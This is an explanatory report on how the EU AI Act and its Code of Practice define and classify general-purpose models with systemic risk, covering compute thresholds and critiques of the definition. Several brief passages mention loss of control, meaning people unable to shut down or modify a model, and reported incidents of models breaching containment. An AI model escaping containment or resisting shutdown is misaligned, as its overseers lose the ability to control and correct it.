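# Does the EU AI Act's systemic-risk regime miss important sources of AI risk?

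## How the EU AI Act picks out models with systemic risk

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules start to apply in stages until August 2028. Most of the rules cover AI products and how people use them, such as software that ranks job applicants. One chapter covers the large models on which developers build such products, and the strictest duties in that chapter apply to providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", or systemic-risk models for short. These providers must test their models for large-scale dangers and act to reduce them. The European Commission, the EU's executive, identifies systemic-risk models mainly by the amount of computation used to train them.

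Critics object that training compute is a poor guide to danger. They point to risks from small or specialised models, moderately capable models with very many users, ordinary models used in sensitive settings, and interactions between many systems. How far the objection holds depends on what the rest of the Act and related laws already cover.

### Models, systems and who answers for them

A model is the trained core of an AI product, a large set of numbers that turns an input into an output. A system is the full product people use, which combines a model with an interface, instructions, filters and often a connection to other software. For example, ChatGPT is a system built on OpenAI's GPT models.

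Duties under the Act depend on a firm's role, as defined in Article 3. (The wording here follows Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act.) Suppose a laboratory in California trains a language model, a software firm in Lyon uses it to build a tool for sorting CVs, and a supermarket chain uses the tool to hire cashiers. The laboratory is the model's provider because it developed the model and put it on the EU market under its own name. This would be true wherever the laboratory was based, and even if it gave the model away free. The software firm is a downstream provider because it builds on someone else's model, and it is also the provider of the finished system. The supermarket chain is the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority. One company can hold several roles, as a laboratory does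 when it sells a chatbot that runs on its own model.

### The layers

*AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, describes the Act as regulating systems by the risks they pose and models by their capabilities.

The Act has three layers of rules for AI systems, and the strictest are outright bans. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. The second layer covers high-risk systems, which are legal but carry heavy requirements. Most are high-risk because of their intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. They include systems for recruitment, credit scoring and exam marking, and safety components of products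 such as surgical robots. The third layer consists of transparency duties. For example, chatbot users must be told that they are dealing with a machine, and deepfakes must be labelled, as the European Commission's *Safer and more transparent AI* (2026) explains. A system outside all three layers, such as a spam filter, faces almost no requirements under the Act.

The chapter on general-purpose models is separate from these layers and was added late. The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems into unacceptable, high and limited risk and had no chapter on models. Such a scheme relies on each system having an intended purpose, but a model that drafts letters, writes code and answers medical questions has no single purpose. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments of the member states, were still working on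 the text. They added rules for general-purpose models, with a stricter tier for the most capable, and settled them in the political deal of December 2023.

### Two numbers

Both tiers of the model chapter rely on the total amount of arithmetic used to train a model, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. (The similar "FLOPS" usually means operations per second, a measure of chip speed.) By a common rule of thumb, the total is about six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) multiplied by the number of word fragments in the training data. Training a model with one billion parameters on about 17 trillion word fragments therefore takes about 10^23 FLOP, and training one with 100 billion parameters on the same data takes about 10^25.

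The lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, helps determine whether a model counts as general-purpose at all. Article 3(63) defines such a model by its "significant generality" and its ability to perform a wide range of distinct tasks. These criteria are hard to check, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer an indicative test of whether training used more than 10^23 FLOP and whether the model can generate language (as text or speech), or images or video from text. The Commission singles out language because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

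The test has exceptions in both directions. A model that took 10^24 FLOP to train but can only transcribe speech passes the test but is not general-purpose. A smaller model that fails it can, exceptionally, be general-purpose if it performs a wide range of tasks competently. The European Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, and chose it because providers can estimate it fairly easily. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. They are dated 18 July 2025. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update, gives the date as 18 July 2026, which is probably a mistake, since there is no sign of a revised version.

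The higher threshold, 10^25 floating-point operations, has a firmer legal basis because it is written into the Act. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more computation than this has "high-impact capabilities", roughly those of the most advanced models, and therefore belongs to the systemic-risk class.

### The routes into the class

Article 51 provides two ways to classify a model as having systemic risk. Under the first, a model qualifies if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Commission can judge with technical tools, indicators and benchmarks. A model above the compute threshold is presumed to have these capabilities, so the Commission does not have to prove them model by model, and the provider bears the burden of showing otherwise.

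Article 52 sets out the procedure. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition, or of learning that it will meet it, so the two-week period can start before training ends. With the notification, the provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model remains classified as having systemic risk.

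The other route is designation. The Commission can decide, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, that a model has capabilities "or an impact" equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It judges this by the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the number of users. After six months, a provider can ask the Commission to reassess the designation if it has new reasons. Designation exists because the threshold was never meant to be the only test. *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers from the European Commission, accepts that some models behind the state of the art may also pose systemic risks through their reach, scalability or scaffolding, which is software around a model that lets it use tools or work through a task in steps.

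The Act therefore allows the Commission to classify models below 10^25 FLOP as having systemic risk, though the Commission may not use this power. It can also change the threshold by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, to keep up with better algorithms and hardware.

### What membership changes

Under Article 53, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, including the model's evaluation results, ready for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It must also tell downstream providers enough about the model's abilities and limits for them to build on it and meet their own obligations. It needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and it must publish a summary of the training content. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its weights and architecture public, are exempt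 from the first two duties but still need the copyright policy and the training summary.

For systemic-risk models, Article 55 adds four things:

- evaluating the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave
- assessing and mitigating systemic risks at EU level, whether they stem from the model's development, its release or its use
- tracking serious incidents and reporting them to the authorities
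- adequate cybersecurity

The open-source exemption falls away as well.

A provider can meet every duty in Article 53 by describing its model accurately and respecting copyright, even if the description shows something alarming. Only Article 55 requires it to look for large-scale dangers and reduce them, and most of the dispute over the threshold is about which providers should have that obligation. Article 55 also covers risks from a model's "use", so providers of models with systemic risk must consider what happens after release. The regime therefore takes more account of deployment than its reliance on training compute suggests. The chapter on general-purpose models contains no such duty for models outside the systemic-risk class.

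Providers can show that they meet either set of duties by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary document published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter applies only to systemic-risk models.

### The timetable, and what the 2026 amendment did to it

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them. Since 2 August 2026 it can demand information, obtain access to models for evaluation and require providers to reduce risks. It can also fine providers up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

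The AI Office used the new powers within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions on Article 55 for providers of systemic-risk models. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and reports that more than 30 companies received requests because they had neither published detailed training summaries nor taken part in informal talks with the Office.

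The EU made its first substantive amendment to the Act just before enforcement began. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. Its largest effect was to delay the rules for high-risk systems, because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, and gave the AI Office sole supervision of certain systems, including those that run on very large online platforms. According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the dates for the rules on general-purpose models did not change. The consolidated text of Article 51 still contains the threshold of 10^25.

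| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models, including systemic-risk models |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties; most transparency rules |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban added by the Omnibus; machine-readable marking for generative systems already on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
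| 2 December 2027 | Rules for listed high-risk uses such as hiring and credit (originally August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

### Three senses of "missed"

Critics who write that the systemic-risk regime "misses" a danger can mean quite different things by it, and the remedies differ too.

The most serious case is a danger that no law requires anyone to address in advance. The Act does not cover systems exclusively for military or national security purposes, or models whose sole purpose is scientific research. Its model chapter also imposes no duties for a specialised model that is not general-purpose, however much compute the training took, and the Act's other rules apply only if someone builds the model into a system that the Act regulates. Criminal and liability law may still apply once harm has happened, but unless another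 statute requires it, nobody has to look for the danger beforehand.

A milder case is a general-purpose model that is below the threshold and has not been designated by the Commission. The Act applies to it, but only through Article 53. For example, the provider of a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP has to document the model and summarise its training content, but Article 53 does not require the provider to find out whether the model would help an amateur break into a hospital's network.

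In many other cases, a risk that falls outside the systemic-risk rules is covered by a different rule. The CV-sorting tool from Lyon, for example, is a high-risk system whatever the size of the model inside it, and EU data protection law applies to the applicants' personal data. Consumer protection and product safety law apply alongside the Act, and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, places duties on the largest platforms. Calling such a risk "missed" is misleading if the other rule deals with the same harm, which depends on the case and the date. The high-risk rules for hiring tools do not apply until December 2027, so at the end of 2026 defenders of the regime cannot yet rely on them. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that even after that date, a tool already on the market stays outside these rules unless its design changes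 significantly.

The opposite complaint is that the regime catches too many models. In April, the journalist Luca Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the threshold, which was conceived in 2023, within months. Bertuzzi (2025) had earlier reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany had pushed for a higher threshold to spare their own firms. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* page describes the threshold as under review. If the Commission raises it, models between the old and new thresholds would lose the presumption of systemic risk and drop to the basic duties, unless the Commission classed them as systemic-risk models on other grounds.

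## What the law counts as a systemic risk

The scope of the duties in Article 55 depends on what counts as a systemic risk. Article 3(64) of the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models, and Article 3(65) uses that term to define systemic risk (European Commission, *Article 3*). The 2026 amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (European Union, 2026), changed other parts of Article 3 but neither of these definitions.

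### Three conditions, and two jobs for one definition

Under Article 3(65), a risk is systemic if it meets three conditions:

- It is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models.
- It has "a significant impact on the Union market". The impact can come from the models' reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
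- It can spread "at scale across the value chain", the line of firms that runs from a model's developer to the people who use products built on the model.

The value-chain condition is the least disputed. If a language model tends to write insecure code, the flaw turns up in every product that relies on it for code. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, call this vertical spread, from a model down into services, and contrast it with the horizontal spread among users that the Digital Services Act addresses. But some dangers fit the condition poorly. A model that breaks out of its developer's test environment can do harm without passing through anyone's product, yet the Code of Practice treats loss of control as a systemic risk in every case.

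The Act uses the definition in two ways. The first is to help decide which models belong to the systemic-risk class. Read on its own, Article 51 seems to make high-impact capabilities sufficient for classification. Hacker and colleagues object that this would include a leading model even if its safeguards were so good that it posed no systemic risk. They therefore read Article 51 together with Article 3(65) and conclude that such capabilities are necessary but not sufficient. Article 52 supports this reading, since it lets a provider argue that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk.

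The definition also determines which risks providers inside the class must assess and mitigate. A danger that falls outside it is not a systemic risk, however capable the model. A narrow definition can therefore keep models out of the class and also let the largest laboratories disregard, for the purposes of Article 55, any harm that their models share with weaker ones. Hacker and colleagues think the drafters conflated what makes a risk systemic with which providers should carry the extra duties. A legislature may have good reasons to impose those duties on only a few firms, such as sparing small companies or concentrating enforcement, but those reasons do not show that other models cannot cause systemic harm.

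### What "specific" means

Most of the dispute is about the word "specific", which Hacker and colleagues think can bear three meanings.

On what might be called the category reading, a risk is specific if that type of danger exists only in the most advanced models. Very few risks would qualify, because older models can also support cyberattacks or disinformation campaigns. The law would therefore exclude many of the dangers its drafters had in mind.

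Article 3(2) defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. On the level reading, a risk is specific if it is significantly higher in the most advanced models than in others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an older model raises the yearly chance of a certain kind of mass-casualty attack by one in a million, and a new model raises it by one in ten thousand. The type of danger is old, but it is a hundred times larger with the new model, so the risk is specific to the new model. If both models raised the chance by one in ten thousand, the risk would be specific to neither, even though the new model would be just as dangerous as in the first case.

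On the presence reading, the risk need only stem from a capability the most advanced models have, even one that many other models share, such as writing text or generating images. Large-scale discrimination and hallucination (the production of false or misleading statements) could then qualify.

Hacker and colleagues would prefer a definition as open as the presence reading, but they conclude that the level reading prevails. Recital 110, in the Act's explanatory preamble, describes systemic risks as increasing with model capabilities, which suggests a matter of degree. Article 51 ties high-impact capabilities to benchmarks and training compute, which would make little sense if the term covered ordinary text generation. The Commission also assumes in its guidelines that only the most advanced models have these capabilities. Hacker and colleagues also cite the Code's list of capabilities, which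 includes help with cyberattacks and biological weapons.

The Code supports them less than they suggest. Its list is expressly non-exhaustive, and it includes handling several modalities, such as text and images, and using tools, which many unremarkable models can do. Neither the Code nor the guidelines binds the Court of Justice. But the argument from Article 51 is strong, because a test that relies on benchmarks and compute identifies models that are ahead of the rest. The level reading is the most likely, though a court could choose another.

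The legal definition of systemic risk excludes any danger that is about as large in weaker models as in the best ones, however large it is. Hacker and colleagues cite image models well behind the frontier that people use to "nudify" photographs of real women and girls. They also cite old AI in banking, where accumulated shortcuts in the software cause recurring failures.

Legislators have since addressed nudification through a separate ban in the 2026 amendment. It covers AI systems intended to produce nudified images without consent, as well as systems that foreseeably and reproducibly produce them and lack adequate safeguards, whatever the size of the underlying model. The ban closes one gap, but legislators wrote it after these applications had spread, which the European Union gives as the reason for an "urgent need" to prohibit them. A duty to look for systemic risks is supposed to identify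 them before they spread.

The level reading is defensible where the danger is deliberate misuse, because an attacker will use the best tool available. If a free older model already gives the same help, restraining the new one achieves little. The Code applies similar logic to theft, exempting a model from its cybersecurity commitment if anyone can download a more capable one. This logic does not apply to harms that are a by-product of ordinary use. If a biased model ranks a woman below less qualified men, she is harmed just as much even if an older model would have done the same.

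### A frontier that moves

Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities relative to those of the most advanced models. Suppose that a model matches the best of 2026 and has twenty million European users. If several rivals have overtaken it by 2028, then on the wording of the Article it no longer has high-impact capabilities, even though the model and its users are the same. Hacker and colleagues call this the "moving target problem". They add that when progress stalls and many models perform about equally well, it becomes unclear which are the most advanced.

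Samuel Carey, a legal scholar at Stockholm University, makes a related objection in *Regulating Uncertainty* (2025). He calls the definition "recursive" because it measures each model against others of its own kind. He argues that the assessment can only be backward-looking, because regulators first have to observe what existing models do.

The fixed compute threshold limits the practical effect of measuring models against the most advanced ones. A model above the threshold is still presumed to have high-impact capabilities after better models appear. The relative standard matters more for models below the threshold, because the Commission can designate one only if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It may also help a provider above the threshold that wants to leave the class and can point to stronger rivals. Hacker and colleagues therefore overstate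 the problem when they write as if older models automatically lose their classification once more advanced ones appear. Their comparison with the Digital Services Act is fair, however, because a platform with 45 million monthly users in the EU keeps its duties when a competitor builds a more advanced one.

### Does a harm have to reach the market?

The condition about the Union market seems odd given the list of interests that follows it. Discrimination violates people's dignity even if it doesn't affect prices, and widespread false political claims may damage a democracy without affecting trade. Hacker and colleagues suspect that the condition comes from the Act's legal basis, Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU harmonise national rules to support its internal market. But legislators could have left the condition out, since the Digital Services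 Act has the same legal basis and its rules on systemic risk don't include one.

On a narrow reading, the market-impact condition refers to economic or commercial effects. Hacker and colleagues prefer a broader reading, in which the Union market is created by law and fundamental rights are part of its structure, so a serious violation of those rights affects the market by definition. The wording of Article 3(65) supports them, because it refers to a market impact "due to" negative effects on fundamental rights, among other things. They concede that this is not conclusive, since the text still seems to require a market impact in addition to the harm itself.

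It is hard to find a danger that this condition alone would exclude. Hacker and colleagues apply the definition to discrimination and environmental damage and find that both meet it even on economic grounds. Biased hiring puts the wrong people in jobs, biased credit scoring keeps capital from people who would repay it, and the European Central Bank has documented the financial risks of climate change. A harm large enough to be systemic will usually cost somebody money. The objection is mainly one of principle, but it matters somewhat in practice because a provider could use the condition as an extra defence in a dispute with the Commission.

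### Five types of risk and four named ones

Neither definition names specific risks, so the Code of Practice does. Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The Commission and the AI Board, which brings together the member states, have confirmed it as an adequate way to show compliance. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, expects that the safety and security chapter may also shape what other countries ask of frontier developers.

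In that chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) starts from five broad types of risk, one for each interest that Article 3(65) names, from public health to society as a whole. Appendix 1.1 gives many examples. Some are obvious, such as major accidents and threats to critical infrastructure. Less obvious ones include the concentration of power and risks to public mental health, privacy, non-discrimination, the environment, animal welfare and democratic processes.

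Appendix 1.4 is much shorter. It contains four "specified systemic risks":

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks:** a model makes it significantly easier to carry out an attack with such weapons, or makes the attack or an accident worse.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** a model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale, for example by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically.
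- **Harmful manipulation:** a model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of important decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personal targeting.

Two appendices between these lists help a provider decide whether some other risk is systemic. Appendix 1.2 repeats the three conditions of Article 3(65) as essential characteristics and adds six contributing ones, including speed, irreversibility and whether the risk grows with the number of users. Appendix 1.3 lists possible sources of risk: 14 capabilities, 10 "propensities" (tendencies in a model's behaviour) and 13 features of a model's configuration and surroundings.

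Under Measure 2.1 of the Code, every signatory must treat the four specified risks as systemic. To identify others, the provider lists possible risks from the five broad types, analyses the nature and sources of each, and decides which are systemic risks stemming from its model.

| | The four specified risks | Any other risk |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides that it is systemic | The Code | The provider, after its own analysis |
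| Scenarios, model tests, risk estimate and monitoring | Always | Once the provider has identified the risk as systemic |
| Test for an acceptable level of risk | Measurable tiers based on capabilities, at least one of which the model has not reached | The same, or other criteria where tiers do not suit the risk |
| Account to the AI Office | Results of the analysis | Results, if any, and a description of how the provider searched |

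Once a provider's own analysis identifies a risk as systemic, that risk is treated nearly the same as the ones every signatory must assess. A signatory may not release a model until it has determined that each identified systemic risk is acceptable, whether the risk is discrimination or biological weapons. However, the provider decides whether a risk such as discrimination enters this process at all.

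The five types of risk include risks to fundamental rights, but the list of four specified risks covers these rights only in passing, under harmful manipulation. Hacker and colleagues call this a "fundamental rights gap". They expect providers and the AI Office to concentrate on the four specified risks, and doubt that discrimination, hallucination or environmental damage will receive much attention in practice.

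### Discrimination, hallucination and environmental damage

Hacker and colleagues test the Act on exactly those three harms.

Discrimination at scale means that an AI system treats people systematically worse because of a protected characteristic, such as sex or ethnicity, across a very large number of decisions. The Digital Services Act names non-discrimination among the rights that large platforms must consider. The AI Act's test is whether the risk is higher in the most advanced models, and the studies that Hacker and colleagues review have mixed results. Training with human or AI feedback can reduce explicit bias in larger models. Jeong and colleagues (2024) found that bias depends on the model and the context, and that larger models are not necessarily fairer. Implicit bias, which appears in a model's associations even when its statements are neutral, seems to have grown with size in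 Meta's Llama models and OpenAI's GPT models.

Since this evidence is mixed, Hacker and colleagues also argue that people use the most advanced models for more purposes and trust them more, so the same amount of bias does more damage. They conclude that large-scale discrimination counts as a systemic risk. The Code partly supports this, since it gives non-discrimination as an example in Appendix 1.1 and lists discriminatory bias among the propensities. But their argument depends on how many people use a model, and only indirectly on what the model can do. A cheap, mediocre model used by half the recruiters in Europe would cause more discrimination than a highly capable one with few customers. A provider could reasonably reply that such harm is specific to popularity and not to high-impact capabilities.

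The 2026 amendment does not close this gap. It allows providers of any AI model to process sensitive personal data, such as data on ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but it expressly creates no obligation to do so.

Hallucination is harder to classify as a systemic risk. Chelli and colleagues (2024) measured hallucination rates of 40 percent for GPT-3.5 and 29 percent for GPT-4. Magesh and colleagues (2025) measured 17 and 33 percent for legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. OpenAI released GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2022 and 2023, so these figures are weak evidence of how often the models of late 2026 hallucinate. The trend matters more for the legal argument, and Hacker and colleagues report that rates generally fall as models become larger and newer. If so, the risk is lower in the most advanced models, and the level reading excludes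 it.

Hacker and colleagues see one narrow way hallucination could still count as a systemic risk. An advanced model may hallucinate less often but more convincingly, with polished prose and plausible references, so people are more likely to act on its errors. The greater harm from each error could then outweigh the lower error rate. Whether it does depends on the setting, and they conclude that the Act "struggles" to capture hallucination.

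The level reading leaves open whether to compare the risk per answer or the total harm that a model causes. At the two older rates, GPT-4 gives fewer false answers per question than GPT-3.5, but it would give more in total if people asked it more than about 1.4 times as many questions. Hallucination is therefore not systemic if the law compares risk per answer, but it could easily count as systemic for a popular advanced model if the law compares total harm. Counting total harm would also make the argument about discrimination much stronger. Recital 110 supports counting the total, because it describes systemic risks as increasing with reach as well as with capabilities. Article 3(65) supports the per-answer comparison, because it ties the risk to capabilities and mentions reach only in connection with the market.

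The Code lists a tendency to hallucinate among the possible sources of systemic risk, and one of the examples of such risk in Appendix 1.1 is risk from "false content". A signatory should therefore consider hallucination when it analyses such a risk, but may conclude that it creates no systemic risk. Hacker and colleagues also write, less precisely, that the Code explicitly recognises hallucination as a potential systemic risk. Outside the model chapter, the rules for high-risk systems require providers to manage hallucination in, for example, a tool for medical devices, but most ordinary chatbots are not high-risk systems. The Digital Services Act helps only where a very large platform or search engine has built the model into its service.

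Hacker and colleagues think environmental damage meets the test for systemic risk. The most advanced models use disproportionate amounts of energy and water. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, add to that consumption with each use. The effects on the market are well documented, and the Code includes the environment among its examples.

This is the least secure of their three results. Article 3(65) requires a link to a model's capabilities, whereas electricity is an input to building and running the model. If engineers could run the same model on a tenth of the power, its capabilities would not change. The Code's long lists of risk sources also omit energy and water use. A provider that left its carbon emissions out of the analysis would have a good defence.

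### Uncertainty as a legal category

Carey's criticism goes beyond the complaint that the definition is too narrow. He argues that the Act gives uncertainty about general-purpose models a legal name without reducing it. In 2023, nobody knew what harm these models would do on a large scale. Legislators responded by creating the category of systemic risk and making duties depend on it, but left its content to be defined later.

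Carey illustrates the problem with an older EU rule on the mesh size of fishing nets. Legislators wanted small fish to escape because scientists believed this would prevent overfishing. Later research suggested that taking the large fish was harmful because it left behind a poorer genetic stock. The law had turned a provisional scientific belief into a norm. Carey argues that the science on general-purpose models is even less settled, so regulators and courts have to find experts who can tell them what counts as a systemic risk. The compute threshold doesn't help them identify which harms the law is meant to prevent.

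Kristina Khutsishvili, a researcher in AI ethics at Cambridge, agrees in *A False Confidence in the EU AI Act* (2025) that the category looks more settled than it is. She objects that the Act presents systemic risk as a technical property of models, when institutions and social conditions largely determine whether harm occurs. The passage she quotes from Recital 110 partly contradicts this, because it includes conditions of misuse and the way a provider releases the model. The Code goes further and lists the vulnerability of the affected social environment as a source of risk.

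Carey argues that private firms will end up filling the gap because they have the expertise, and that they will tend to recognise the risks they can quantify and model technically. His evidence is the third draft of the Code, from early 2025, which placed risks to fundamental rights among "other types of risk for potential consideration". Providers had to assess the risks on the main list but could merely consider the others.

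The final text only partly supports Carey. Independent experts wrote it, and it commits signatories to identifying risks beyond those on the short list. Harmful manipulation is on that list, although it is difficult to measure. Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* reports that the Commission and the signatories were still discussing how to build realistic test scenarios for it in settings such as chatbots, third-party applications and AI agents. The text better supports Carey's view of what happens after risks are identified. Signatories set their own criteria for an acceptable risk and judge whether their models meet them, although they must justify both the criteria and the judgement to the AI Office.

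### The dispute over the short list

During the drafting of the Code, people disagreed about what systemic risk should cover, a disagreement that recurs in much of AI policy. Some wanted it to mean extreme dangers to society, including threats to human existence, while others wanted equal attention for violations of fundamental rights, which already happen and affect many vulnerable people. Hacker and colleagues describe the outcome as a compromise and note that a broad list of risks would have made it harder for providers to predict their costs.

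"Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional", a March 2025 Tech Policy Press article cited by Carey, criticised the third draft and urged the drafters not to undermine the Act with "a faulty Code of Practice". Its legal point is serious because Article 3(65) lists fundamental rights alongside public health and safety without ranking them. A voluntary code cannot lawfully rank one of these interests below the others when the legislature put them on the same level.

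The main defence of the short list is that the AI Office can enforce it. A signatory that has not tested whether its model helps people make biological weapons has plainly broken its commitment, whereas one that has not examined "risks to fundamental rights" can say it considered them and found nothing systemic. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) already said that providers should know as clearly as possible how to satisfy the detailed measures, and that the rules should be stricter for more significant risks and for uncertain risks of severe harm.

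This is a good argument for a short list, but it does not explain why discrimination is missing from it. Researchers have measured bias in language models for years, and a provider could set measurable limits for it at least as easily as for manipulation or loss of control. The definition is a better explanation, because experts who adopted the level reading would look for dangers that grow steeply with capabilities, and help with weapons or cyberattacks fits that description much better than bias does.

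Defenders can also point to Measure 2.1, which lets signatories consider other risks. *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), by ALLAI, a Dutch organisation for responsible AI, describes risk identification as starting from the five broad types, with potential harm to democratic processes among the examples. The final wording is also firmer than the third draft's, since signatories "will draw upon" the examples when they compile their lists. They must describe how they searched for risks in the report they send to the AI Office before release, so there would be a record if a provider dropped fundamental rights. Samwald and colleagues also instruct signatories to resolve doubts about the appendix in good faith, using the Act's definitions of risk and systemic risk.

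Those definitions are also the weak point of this reply. Any risk that enters through Measure 2.1 must have the essential characteristics in Appendix 1.2, including being specific to high-impact capabilities. A provider that adopts the level reading can put hallucination on its initial list, find that its newest model hallucinates less than older ones, and remove it in good faith. The Code cannot be broader than the Act on this point, so critics who want discrimination or hallucination firmly inside the regime have to persuade the Court of Justice or the legislature, not only the Code's drafters.

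Supervision may still broaden in practice. On 23 November 2026, the scientific panel that advises the AI Office discussed the scope of its first projects. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* lists the areas as evaluations, cyber risk, loss of control, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and "harmful manipulation and socio-technical risks". The Commission does not define "socio-technical risks", but the term usually refers to harms that arise from how technology, people and institutions interact, which would include discrimination. So far the panel has contributed questions for OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents in which models breached containment, which fall under loss of control. The AI Office has also invited panel members to propose their own topics.

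## The training-compute threshold and what it measures

How useful the 10^25 FLOP threshold is to a regulator depends on how developers calculate training compute and how closely that figure tracks a model's capabilities and the harm it may cause.

### From parameters and tokens to FLOP

For most language models, the rule of thumb for estimating training compute is:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) that the model processes in training. The 6 is the approximate number of operations the computer performs per parameter for each token. It performs about two, a multiplication and an addition, to produce the model's prediction, and about four more to calculate how to adjust the model.

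Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the threshold. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, arrives at the same figure. Meta would have crossed the threshold after about 4.1 trillion tokens, roughly a quarter of the way through training.

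Developers can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reach in practice. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) calculates that one Nvidia A100 chip performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. A thousand of these chips would need about a year to reach the threshold of 10^25 operations, or two years at the 50 percent utilisation that the European Commission assumes in its worked examples. In its 2024 questions and answers, the Commission estimated that training a model at the threshold costs tens of millions of euros.

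### What providers have to count

Under Recital 111 of the Act, training compute includes all computation meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, including pre-training (the main training run), synthetic data generation, and fine-tuning. In its guidelines, the European Commission asks providers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a provider generates 100 private training examples with a model and keeps the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100.

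The Commission also lists what providers can leave out:

- safety tests and other diagnostics
- failed experiments, and research that only teaches the developers something
- synthetic data that anyone can access
- auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during training
- the larger "parent" model in distillation

Some of these exclusions can determine whether a model crosses the threshold. Suppose a laboratory uses 10^25 FLOP on experiments to find a more efficient training method, then trains a model with that method using 6 × 10^24 FLOP. Only the final run counts, so the model stays below the threshold, even though developing it took 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP in total.

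The compute figure is also inexact, because the Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30 percent. A model reported at 9 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have used 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the threshold.

Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute. They point out that fine-tuning usually takes about 1 percent as much compute as pre-training, and 14 percent in the largest ordinary case they know of. Downstream firms also fine-tune the same model repeatedly, so measuring the compute each time would be impractical. But they also cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can raise capabilities as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Neither way of counting captures these gains. Under the Commission's rule, fine-tuning that uses 1 percent as much compute as pre-training adds only that amount to the total, however much the model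 improves.

### Notifying the Commission and contesting the result

The European Commission expects providers to estimate a model's compute before the main training run starts, because they already have to reserve the chips in advance. An estimate above the threshold starts the two-week period for notification. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider must keep monitoring compute, since later training of the same model adds to the total. The notification gives the amount of compute to two significant figures and explains how the provider estimated it.

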